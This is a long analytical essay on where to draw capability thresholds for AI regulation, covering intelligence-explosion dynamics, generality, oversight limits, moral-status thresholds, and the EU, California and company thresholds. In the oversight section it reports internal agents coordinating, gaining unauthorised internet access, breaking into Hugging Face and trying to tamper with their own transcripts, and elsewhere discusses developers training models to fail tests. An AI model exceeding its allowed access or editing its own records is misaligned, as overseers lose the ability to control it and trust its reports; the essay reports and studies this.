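AI can propose many experiments quickly, but running them takes chips, so a shortage of computing power could keep gradual gains from setting off an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to test whether more thinking can make up for a lack of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. Much seems to depend on whether useful experiments have to grow as the largest models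 grow. If they do, according to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off an explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have reduced the computing power that experiments need, so the shortage may ease as progress continues.

AI may also improve only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI makes only the second more efficient. Cutting that stage's cost tenfold lowers the total from $100 million to $55 million, but cutting it a hundredfold lowers the total only to $50.5 million. Progress looks explosive at first and then almost stops, because the first stage hasn't improved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They think acceleration is more likely in narrow tasks with quick, reliable checks, such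 as making code run faster, than across everything that matters to the economy.

Revenue has the opposite effect. A better model earns more money, which buys more chips and data for building a still better model. This loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could exceed 1 even if neither would alone.

Training runs can take three months or more, and this delay slows growth a little like Fermi's delayed neutrons did. Even at a rate above 1, growth is slow if each round takes months. Companies can shorten the rounds by repeatedly improving one model after its main training. This could cause a company to lose its margin for correcting mistakes, even if it hadn't built anything smarter.

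The critical rate is a candidate for a found boundary. It is sharp in theory, and companies might detect it in time if they looked hard and published what they saw. But it has no moral weight by itself. If chess software began to improve itself at an accelerating rate, nobody would have any new duties. The rate matters because of what people lose when AI improves faster than they can respond. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture each dose of vaccine and give it to a patient. This is a good reason to become more careful well before the rate reaches 1. The hidden line here is the kind that the official has reason to fear, like the load at which a bridge gives way.

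### Generality

Many people would put the boundary elsewhere, at the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argue that it has already arrived, start from the common definition of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The word "almost" makes this definition vague. In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story objected that the definition also shifts during the argument. Chen and colleagues say that a disembodied alien who communicates by radio would be intelligent, so a machine does not need a body. Story agreed that the alien might be intelligent, but said that it could not control a body, so it would fail the original definition if controlling a body is a core human ability.

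People who need a usable definition therefore pick a number. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind prepare for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. That cutoff is a sensible choice, and the 98th percentile would have been too. The wording can also matter a lot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of human work. The two phrases sound like the same event, but the dates are 69 years apart, partly because full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines.

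In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes a "jump to universality" that would give generality a sharp boundary. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger. Switching to ten digits whose value depends on their place was a small change, made for convenience, but it let people write every whole number. Computers are similar. A simple calculator that can only work through a fixed list of steps can do a limited set of calculations. If it also has an instruction that sends it back to an earlier step when some result is zero, and enough memory, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can.

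Deutsch thinks human beings made such a jump and can in principle explain anything that anyone can explain. If he is right, an AI system either has this power or lacks it, and a modest improvement might be enough for a system to gain it.

It is hard to extend the idea of universality from computing to understanding. Even a cheap laptop is universal in the computing sense, apart from its limited memory, and nobody regards a laptop as a general intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher, doubted in the same comments that Turing, who worked out the idea of a universal machine, would have applied it to intelligence. A universal machine can imitate any other, but usually much more slowly, and speed seems to be part of what people mean by intelligence. There is also no test for a universal ability to explain. A finite set of questions cannot distinguish a system with unlimited reach from one with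 very wide reach, and a failure might show only that the system needed more time. So if Deutsch's boundary exists, it is sharp, but people would probably not recognise that a system had crossed it until years afterwards.

Its moral importance depends on what comes with it. Deutsch thinks that a machine with this power would be a person. Chen and colleagues compare present systems to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They hold that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence, so on their account a fully general system might have no moral responsibility. A company could also build systems that were superhuman at finding security holes and useless at everything else, and the official would need to worry about those long before any system became general.

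### When nobody can check the work

Shah and colleagues expect that a system will become harder to supervise as its abilities move further beyond its overseer's, especially if it works at machine scale and speed. This suggests a boundary at the point where people can no longer tell whether a system has done what they wanted. That point depends on the overseer as well as the system. A team with good software might easily check a system that one tired reviewer could not.

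People usually lose the ability to understand a system before they lose the ability to check its results. Someone can check a completed sudoku that she could never have solved, and a proof-checking program can confirm a proof that nobody has followed. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. Not understanding a system is therefore tolerable when people can test its results quickly. It is worse when the results take years to appear, as with economic advice, or when a single bad result would be a disaster.

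One part of oversight does have a critical point. Suppose reviewers can check an average of 50 changes to a program each day, and the changes arrive at random and vary in how long they take to check. If a system makes 45 changes a day, about 9 will be waiting or under review on average. At 49.5 a day, there will be about 99, and at 50 or more the backlog will grow without limit. The two averages are again 1/(1 − *k*), minus one, where *k* is now the ratio of the work arriving to the work reviewers can check. Hiring more reviewers raises the critical point.

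Managers would rarely let the queue grow. Reviewers would hurry, skim, or approve whatever looked normal, so the boundary might show up as worse checking with no backlog. Reviewers are certainly under pressure. Anthropic says that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Chan and colleagues report that in March 2026 AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development by itself, with people giving only broad direction, and that by August the figure was 26%.

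They also describe an incident that shows why a system need not be much cleverer than its overseers to escape them. OpenAI had roughly 1,200 internal agents working separately on cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. People did find out, so oversight had not failed entirely, but overseers can't rely on a record that the system can edit.

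The natural remedy is to use AI to check AI, as Shah and colleagues plan to do, but Chan and colleagues regard doing this reliably as an unsolved problem. A long chain of checkers is also less reliable than its individual links. Suppose people check one model, that model checks a slightly stronger one, and so on for ten links, each with a 95% chance of holding. If the links fail independently, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance of holding. This resembles a sorites series, because steps that are each nearly safe add up to an unsafe sequence.

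Overall loss of oversight is a matter of degree, since it depends on how many faults people catch. It is easier to detect than generality, because a company can plant known faults in a system's work and count how many its reviewers find. That method misses kinds of faults that nobody thought to plant. People can also cross this boundary without any change in the system. If researchers stop doing the work themselves, they gradually lose the expertise needed to notice faults.

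Of the candidates, the point at which no human can assess an AI system's reasons has the strongest case for moral weight. Nobody can check every move of the best chess programs, but that does not matter, because nothing depends on them. It does matter when an AI system decides who gets a loan or a prison sentence, or writes the safety rules for its successor, because the people affected have a claim to reasons that someone can assess. Patients already rely on surgeons they cannot judge, but other surgeons can judge them. If no human could judge the AI system's reasons, people would lose a protection they have had until now, and that comes close to a difference in kind. The duty to keep that protection begins before it is gone, though, so whoever writes the rule has to choose how much oversight is enough.

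### Faster, more numerous or better

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways in which a system could greatly exceed human intellect. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that a person is smarter than a chimpanzee.

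Speed and numbers are matters of degree, and any line at 10 or 1,000 times human speed would be a convention. Quality sounds more like a change in kind, since it suggests tasks that lesser minds would fail at regardless of their number or how long they took. Voting is a simple case in which numbers can't replace ability. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each is right exactly half the time, adding people doesn't help, and if each is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Likewise, pooling the votes of a thousand of the baboons that fell to chance on the two-icon displays would not have improved their accuracy.

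Deutsch would deny that any mind could surpass ours as ours surpasses a baboon's. If people can in principle explain whatever can be explained, then a better mind is only a faster one with more memory, and the idea of a quality superintelligence is mistaken. Bostrom's side can answer that some things people could explain in principle are out of their reach in practice, such as a proof that would take human mathematicians longer than the age of the universe. That seems right, but it reduces the difference in quality to an enormous difference in speed, and no particular speedup marks where a difference in quality begins.

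People would also find it hard to recognise quality. If experts could follow a system's result once they saw it, the system might only have searched faster than they had. If they could not follow it even after a patient explanation, they would have trouble telling a deep result from nonsense, though they could sometimes test its consequences, for instance by building the machine it described. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, may already be an example in one narrow field. Shah and colleagues credit it with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's, and laboratories can check its predictions without sharing that intuition.

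A higher quality of mind would not obviously change what people owe the system or what it could demand of them. We don't give brilliant physicists more rights than slow ones. People worry mostly about what such a system could do, and a system might be able to do those things through speed and numbers alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches experts at AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. Shah and colleagues think that just automating present human abilities, and running them faster and on a larger scale, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people achieve. If they are right, a rule triggered only by a new quality of mind would take effect after most of the danger it was meant to prevent had arrived.

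## Can a cutoff be justified when cases on either side barely differ?

Most of the candidate boundaries for AI still require someone to pick the exact point. Suppose an official requires six months of outside testing for any model that scores 50 or more on a test of hacking skill. One company releases its model at once because it scores 49, but a rival has to wait because its model scores 50. The rival can fairly complain that a tiny difference in score led to a large difference in treatment. Philosophers call this the arbitrariness objection, and they have developed it most fully for moral status, where much more than a delay can be at stake.

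### Enough of an ability

A being has moral status if people can have duties to it for its own sake. Many philosophers think this depends on having enough of a mental ability, such as reasoning or making choices. But then one being could have moral status while another with very slightly less of the ability does not. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, objects that such theories base a momentous difference in status on an insignificant difference in ability.

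Floris and Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the Threshold for Moral Status*, point out that the objection that beings on either side of a threshold barely differ applies even if everyone agrees on which ability matters. They distinguish this objection from the question of why beings far above the threshold don't have a higher status than those just above it, which a theory of human equality must also explain.

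John Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that natural abilities can justify equal rights for people above the threshold, even though no natural ability is equal in everyone. The basis for equality need only be a "range property", such as being inside a circle. A point near the centre and a point near the edge are equally inside it.

For people, the range property is what Rawls called moral personality. Someone has it if she has at least a minimum capacity for a plan for her own life and a sense of justice. An infant qualifies because she will normally develop these capacities. A person with an unusually fine sense of justice may make a better judge, and may receive the benefits that go with the post, but she has the same basic liberties as everyone else. Rawls thought people overlook this solution because they assume morality aims to maximise something. If the goal were the greatest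 total satisfaction, it might make sense to give more rights to people who are better at being satisfied.

Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, imagines a theory on which taller is better and everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen of the moral universe. He asks why, if height is what matters, someone of six feet eight doesn't outrank someone of six feet one. Similarly, he argues, Rawls gives no plausible reason for ignoring differences in the sense of justice above the minimum, and doesn't try to say where the minimum is. Rawls's circle example shows that range properties exist, but not that being inside the circle matters more than the distance from its centre.

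One defence of a cutoff is that ability beyond it is a matter of luck, like natural talent, and luck should not affect anyone's status. Floris (2023) replies in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality* that reaching the cutoff is a matter of luck too, which seems decisive against this defence. Floris proposes that equality rests on an attitude we owe to people. One might think, for example, that ranking citizens by their wisdom would insult them even if the ranking were accurate. This could explain why nobody should rank people who are above the cutoff against one another, but we would still need a way to tell which beings we owe the attitude to.

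Christiano (2014) describes the remaining choice as a dilemma. On the first view, differences in rational capacity produce some differences in status, perhaps alongside equality in another respect. On the second, differences in capacity above a threshold are like differences in talent, and call for some redistribution instead of unequal status. Christiano leans slightly towards the second view but finds neither entirely satisfactory.

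Rawls has a better reply in his remark that "those who can give justice are owed justice". If equal rights belong to anyone who can take part in fair cooperation, then extra ability need not bring extra rights, just as a runway long enough for an airliner is no more usable for that airliner if it is a kilometre longer. A range property makes sense when its purpose requires only enough of something. Cooperation probably doesn't quite meet that condition, since some people keep fair terms much more reliably than others. A rule about dangerous AI usually doesn't meet it either, because a model well above the threshold can generally do more harm than one just above it.

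### Could a greater being outrank us?

Rawls's range has a minimum and no maximum, so personhood would be the highest moral status. Allen Buchanan, writing about human enhancement in 2009, defended this view, which he called the Moral Equality Assumption. He argued that people have their special status because they can give each other reasons and hold each other accountable. A radically enhanced person might do this much better than we do, and might be more admirable, but her moral status would be no higher.

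In *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, Gray (2020) contrasts Buchanan with several philosophers who doubt that our moral status is the highest possible. Nicholas Agar notes that we sacrifice rocks before animals and animals before persons, so persons might be sacrificed before some greater being. It would be very convenient for us if we happened to be at the top. Jeff McMahan starts from the idea that killing one person to save another is wrong, but killing one to save a great many is perhaps permissible. Saving a given number of ordinary people might then justify sacrificing one of us but not one of these greater beings.

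Stan Husi, whom Gray also discusses, thinks a threshold like Buchanan's is lopsided. Someone just above it would lose most of her status if she lost a little ability, but gaining the same amount would change nothing. Lopsidedness is not always a fault, though. A driver who barely passed her test would have failed if she were slightly worse, but improving won't get her a better licence. The driving test is clearly justified in working this way because the state needs drivers to be safe enough. Buchanan's theory needs a similar reason, and accountability may provide one.

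Buchanan recognised that his argument does not remove the practical worry. People who play bridge may fairly stop playing with someone who can only manage Go Fish, a children's card game. Enhanced people might similarly exclude others from joint decisions while granting that they had equal status. A machine that could give and respond to reasons might do the same. If Buchanan is right, its moral status would be equal to ours, however clever it was, but people could still lose their part in those decisions.

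### Thresholds that change only a little

Floris and Timmer begin with the view, which they call the Standard Response, that the threshold for moral status is vague but the vagueness is harmless. They make the strongest case for it using the example of the voting age, which someone has to choose, but only from a narrow range such as 16 to 21.

Some argue that a vague cutoff doesn't work for moral status. The unclear range has edges of its own, and cases on either side of those edges barely differ either, as with any middle category. How much vagueness we can tolerate also depends on the stakes. "You can play outside until it gets dark" is a good rule even though nobody knows exactly when it gets dark. A rule that decides whether a being's life counts for much or little needs a better reason for where it draws the line.

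A law of nature can justify a cutoff, as with the freezing point of water, and so can convention, as with the pass mark on an exam. Floris and Timmer argue that no law of nature sets a cutoff for moral status, and that convention is a bad guide because people have used it to exclude those they despised. They allow that certain combinations of abilities might "click" into something new, and think this more plausible for consciousness than for autonomy. If someone found such a combination, a large change in status at that point would be much easier to defend.

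Until then, they recommend keeping the threshold but making it matter less. On their **moderate discontinuity view**, status may change at the threshold, but only moderately, and any large difference in status between two beings must come mainly from how far apart they are. They compare this with the strong view using a scale with the threshold at 5. Status measures how much a being's interests count. The strong view's figures at 4 and 6 are theirs, and the rest are illustrations.

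| Degree of ability | Example | Strong view | Small jump, then still rising | Small jump, then level | No jump, then level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mouse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Dolphin | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Three-year-old child | 10 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | Adult | 10 | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Most people believe that all persons have equal status and that persons rank far above animals. Floris and Timmer's conclusion is controversial because they keep the first belief and give up the second. As the table shows, the strong view preserves both, but the child then counts two and a half times as much as the dolphin because of a small difference in ability. If the jump is small and the line then stays level, the adult equals the child, but neither is far above the dolphin. If the line instead keeps rising, the adult is far above the dolphin but also well above the child.

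They have a good answer to the being just below the line, who loses little by being there. They have less to say to Arneson, because two of their three versions still count every difference in ability below 5 and none above it, and someone can still ask why differences stop counting there. The arbitrariness also partly moves from the place of the threshold to the size of the jump, since no principle determines how large a moderate jump is. And a reader may reasonably reject the claim that small differences can't have large effects if they are surer that a child matters far more than a dolphin.

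Their idea transfers to AI as a rule of thumb that rules should change at a line only as much as the reason for putting it there can justify. A true critical point, where a process starts to sustain itself, could justify a drastic change. A number chosen from a range of equally good ones could justify much less if the difference between cases on either side were the only reason for having a line, but laws usually have other reasons for one.

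### The case for a stipulated line

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 50 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". The standard fits each case better in principle, because 50 may be too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road. But a driver can't be sure what speed a court will later call reasonable, and two courts may disagree. With a rule, she knows the limit before she sets out, and a police officer can enforce it with a radar gun.

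Case-by-case judgement also gives power to whoever does the judging. A voting age of 18 is crude, since some 16-year-olds understand politics better than many adults. The obvious alternative is to test each person's understanding. Several American states had literacy tests for voters, and officials used them to keep Black citizens from voting. An official cannot do that with a birth certificate. An age limit is also fairer than it looks at any one moment, because nearly everyone who is too young today will be old enough later. (A dolphin on the wrong side of a threshold for moral status has no such prospect.)

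A cutoff can be justified without a reason for its exact number. Suppose a town finds that delays and crashes on a road cost 2,500/*v* + *v*²/100 cents per trip when cars travel at *v* kilometres an hour. The first term is the cost of delay, which falls as cars go faster, and the second is the cost of crashes, which rises. The total is about 92 cents at 30, 76 at 45, 75 at 50, 76 at 55 and 125 at 100. The town has a strong reason to set a limit of around 50 and hardly any reason to prefer 50 to 48. It should still choose one number and post it.

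A driver slightly over the speed limit can complain that her speed was hardly more dangerous than a legal one, but she could say that about any limit. According to Bruers (2023), in *Unwanted Arbitrariness*, an arbitrary choice is objectionable when it is made without following a rule and has consequences that at least one person cannot consistently want. An official who fines some drivers at 56 but lets her friends go at 70 clearly makes such a choice, whereas a town that sets the limit at 50 rather than 48 and applies it to everyone seems not to.

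A fixed line is also easier to defend in negotiation. If an official judges each model on its merits, every company will argue its case. But once she has published a cutoff of 50, a company with a model at 51 has to argue for an exception, and she can reply that the next company will ask for 52. The drawback is that she may refuse an exception for a model that is safe.

Lines matter even more when parties who don't fully trust each other have to agree. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two of them could not communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Many other places and times would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of these. Schelling used the same idea to explain why armies that agree on little else have kept to "no poison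 gas". "Some gas" would raise questions about how much and where, while "none" is a limit that both sides can see and know the other can see.

Rival AI companies or governments are in a similar position. They might agree more easily on a round number, or on a limit one of them already observes, than on the number a careful study would recommend. Easier agreement is an advantage, but the number that is easiest to agree on can be a bad one. If the dangerous range starts at 40, a cutoff of 50 is too high, even if 50 is the number everyone thinks of.

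### One line, several steps or a slope

A rule about capability can have one sharp line, several steps, or duties that rise continuously. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, state the basic difficulty, which is that most risks vary continuously while thresholds divide companies into separate groups. To compare the three designs, suppose that models score from 0 to 100 on a test, and that the rule sets how much a developer must spend on safeguards, *D*, in millions of dollars, when its model scores *s*:

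- **One line:** *D* = 0 if *s* is below 50, and *D* = 10 if *s* is 50 or more.
- **Four steps:** *D* rises by 2.5 each time *s* reaches 20, 40, 60 and 80.
- **Continuous:** *D* = *s*/10.

On a graph, the one-line rule has a single large jump, the stepped rule has several smaller jumps, and the continuous rule has a steady slope. The invented figures below show how the three rules perform.

| | One line | Four steps | Continuous |
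|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between spending and danger, if danger rises evenly | $2.5 million | $0.75 million | 0 |
| Average gap, if all the danger begins at 50 | 0 | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Most that a one-point error in the score can change | $10 million | $2.5 million | $0.1 million |
| Scores at which faking a lower result pays, if faking costs $0.5 million a point | 50 to 68 | The first four on each step | None |

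The best rule depends on how danger grows with capability. If it grows smoothly, safeguards that increase gradually are exactly right, and a single cutoff at 50 is badly wrong for models near it. If there is a real boundary at 50, the single cutoff is right, and gradual safeguards would burden harmless models while restricting dangerous ones too little. Since nobody is certain which is true, increasing safeguards in four steps is a reasonable hedge.

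A sharp cutoff magnifies the effect of measurement errors. Suppose the test is typically off by about three points. A model whose true score is 52 will score below 50 about a quarter of the time and avoid every safeguard. If the developer may run the test five times and report the lowest score, the chance of avoiding them rises to about three in four. Under the continuous rule, doing this would lower the score by three or four points and save the developer roughly $350,000. Requiring developers to report the average of all their tests would help under any design.

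People can also change what they do to stay under a cutoff. American employers with at most ten workers are partly exempt from keeping logs of workplace injuries, which is a small reason not to hire an eleventh. If an AI developer makes its model worse at hacking in order to score 49, the rule has worked. But if it only trains the model to fail the test, the rule has made things worse, because the official now believes the model is less dangerous than it is. A cliff gives only developers near it a strong incentive to do one or the other, while a ramp gives everyone a weak one. The table assumes that faking is expensive. If faking a point cost less than $100,000, every developer on the ramp would gain by faking as many points as it could.

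A sharp cutoff is easier to enforce. The official only has to decide whether a model is above or below 50, and for most models the answer is obvious. Under the continuous rule the exact score always matters, so every developer has a reason to dispute it. A continuous rule also assumes that each extra point adds the same amount of danger, which AI benchmarks rarely justify. The staircase rule falls between the two, but the official has to defend four numbers instead of one.

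Whichever design she chooses, the official needs a quantity that she can measure early enough and check herself. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate the computing power for a training run before it starts, but can test the model only once it exists. They also warn, citing earlier AI policy in New York, that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

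Some duties can't be increased gradually. A developer can buy more or less insurance and spend more or fewer hours on testing, but it can't publish half a model for download. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, allows for this by combining thresholds with a continuous scale in a framework for systems that might be conscious. Evidence about traits such as capacity for suffering, self-awareness and agency triggers new kinds of duty at set levels. At a low level the developer has to document its design decisions, at a higher one it needs an ethical review, and higher still it needs something like the system's consent before altering how it thinks. Within each level, the weight people give to the system's welfare rises continuously with the evidence.

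Mikeda applies the framework to Replika, an AI companion app. Replika remembers earlier conversations, which is enough for the lowest level of having a continuing story of itself. Its expressions of feeling count for little, because the company trained it on emotional conversation and it would produce them whether or not it felt anything. Mikeda therefore asks for evidence about how a system is built as well as how it behaves, and for several kinds of evidence that agree, since imitating one sign of consciousness is easier than imitating them all. A rule about dangerous abilities could use the same mixture, with testing increasing smoothly with the score and a sharp cutoff only for the decision to let people download the model.

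## Where have laws and AI companies placed their thresholds, and on what grounds?

Laws and company policies contain many thresholds for AI. Some are based on the computing power used to train a model, some on an ability that calls for safeguards, and the most ambitious would forbid superintelligence. It helps to ask what each one measures, what that measurement stands in for, and whether the people who set it claim that systems beyond it differ in kind.

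### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine companies for neglecting them in August 2026.

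California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. Developers above it must publish safety information about new models and report critical incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take 116 days to reach 10²⁶.

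These laws use the amount of computation spent on training as a proxy for a model's capability, and capability as a proxy for danger. Under the AI Act, crossing 10²⁵ operations is only evidence of "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer may therefore argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may add a model that stayed below the threshold. California and New York also use round numbers to define the danger itself, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Neither state claims that models change in nature at 10²⁶ operations. The AI Act comes closer to such a claim because it treats systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, but it still uses the number only as a convenient sign of capability.

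Training compute has become a less reliable sign of capability. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. IT之家 and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) credit the statement to Jared Kaplan, who published the company's loss figures that day. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) credits it to his co-founder Sam McCandlish, and adds that some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier. Under California's definition, a model below that line is not a "frontier model", whatever it can do.

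The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. If developers have needed only a third as many operations each year as the year before to reach the same ability, then an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. A fixed threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year.

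McCandlish drew much the same lesson, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said that much recent progress came from better algorithms rather than more computing power, and that relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects this to catch more of its own models than its rivals' because it thinks it trains more efficiently. Outsiders can't check this, since the companies mostly keep these figures secret. If the need for computing power keeps falling by two thirds a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would make up for only a little over two years of progress.

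Compute thresholds are still useful because computing power is the one quantity a developer can estimate before training starts. They work best as a trigger for closer testing, since testing a weak model by mistake does little harm. But a strong model below the threshold gets no test, so a compute threshold needs to be paired with another way to include models, such as the Commission's power to add them by name.

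### Abilities that trigger safeguards

SB 53 lets large developers choose the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but requires them to explain their choice. Most of them already had such thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, and then tests for them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites METR's comparison of twelve company policies, in which nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

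The same paper collected the wording that the three leading companies were using in July 2026. The table paraphrases it.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help to attackers with low to medium resources |
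| Cyberattacks | No threshold since February 2026 | Removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| AI research | Doubling the rate of AI progress | A new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |

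These lines match what people fear more closely than a count of operations does. They also sound like differences in kind, since a novice either can or can't make a weapon with the model's help. But nobody can test a model against words such as "significant" and "meaningful" without putting a number on them. For one of its biological thresholds, Anthropic compared laboratory plans that people wrote with and without a model's help, and planned to treat a doubling of scores as a warning signal. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold. The next version, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 probably means nothing, and the later dip may mean nothing either.

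Anthropic and OpenAI have each treated a model as over a threshold when they were unsure whether it had crossed it. Anthropic applied its safeguards for the lower biological threshold to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5 as having "High" biological capability without definitive evidence that it did. This is the right response to a borderline case if the harm would be much worse than the burden of the safeguards.

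It works less well at the upper threshold, for help with novel weapons. Anthropic said in April 2026 that many existing models already met its description if read literally. It added that this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risks, but a threshold does not bind a company much if the company decides what it means after seeing the test results. According to thezvi, Anthropic also wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its own policy alongside it.

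The cyber thresholds differ in what they measure. OpenAI's describes what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm that would result, so the same model can cross the first and not the second. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to translate one into the other by estimating harm as

expected harm = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success

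and then multiplying by a factor for how widely the company releases the model. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed and each success costs $1 million, which makes $100 million. If a publicly available model doubles both the number of attacks and the success rate, the total is $400 million, so the model adds $300 million. If only vetted customers could use it and the factor were 0.2, it would add $60 million. If anyone could download it and the factor were 4, it would add $1.2 billion. (All these figures are invented.) On this approach a threshold belongs to a model together with a way of releasing it, and nobody has to claim that the model differs in kind from its predecessor. Somebody does have to say how many dollars of expected harm are too many.

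The paper found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons, because attacks have been so rare that nobody can check an estimate against what happened. Part of its case on cyberattacks is firmer. Researchers have built a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path, and an outsider can verify whether a model ever completes all 32 steps. This is the most principled test in any of these frameworks, because an attack that stops at step 31 usually fails. It still needs a rule about how many attempts the model gets.

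### Five times faster for three months

The thresholds for AI research concern the speed of progress. Anthropic's is a doubling, which it explains as two years' worth of normal progress in one year. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for "several months". If "several" means three, both thresholds involve 12 months of extra progress, because three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth and a year at double speed produces 24.

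*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes the fivefold version as a common minimum. It is the harder one to reach, so a company that has promised to act at a doubling should have no objection to acting at five times. To apply it, take a company's newest leading model and an earlier one that came out at least three months before, and divide the gain in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the time between them:

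*r* = (*C*_new − *C*_old) / (*t*_new − *t*_old)

Here *C* is a model's score and *t* is its release date. The threshold is crossed when *r* is at least five times *r*₀, the company's normal rate.

The paper applies the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It scored 161, up from Opus 4.5's 145 about 134 days earlier, a gain of 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, the paper uses the 16 points that Anthropic gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 16.4 a year. The gain with Mythos was therefore 2.66 times as fast as normal, and Mythos would have had to score about 175 to cross the line.

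The normal rate has to come from a fixed period. Suppose progress doubled in speed every year. Compared with a fixed starting year, it would be two, four and then eight times as fast, so it would cross the line in the third year. Compared with the year before, it would always be twice as fast, so the rule would never apply. The forged Vermeers could get worse because they, too, were judged against a moving standard.

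The rule is clearer than phrases like "substantially accelerating", and outsiders can apply it to public scores. But the reasons for choosing five times and three months do not rule out four or six. The fivefold line also does not mark the critical point at which AI research would sustain its own acceleration. A company could pass that point while progressing at only twice its old speed, or reach five times its old speed for a while without passing it, by buying many more chips. The paper accepts that its rule cannot tell these causes apart, but argues that faster progress would justify extra caution whatever the cause. It also accepts that the rule measures past progress, since a new model's score reflects work that people did before they had that model to help them.

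Anthropic's threshold is forward-looking, so the company could declare in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on models it had not yet built. This can be consistent with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, which according to Zinner stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's estimate of the speed-up does little to settle whether Anthropic has met the threshold, since its range, which The Indian Express gives as 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, includes 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the company had already met the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had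 seen it.

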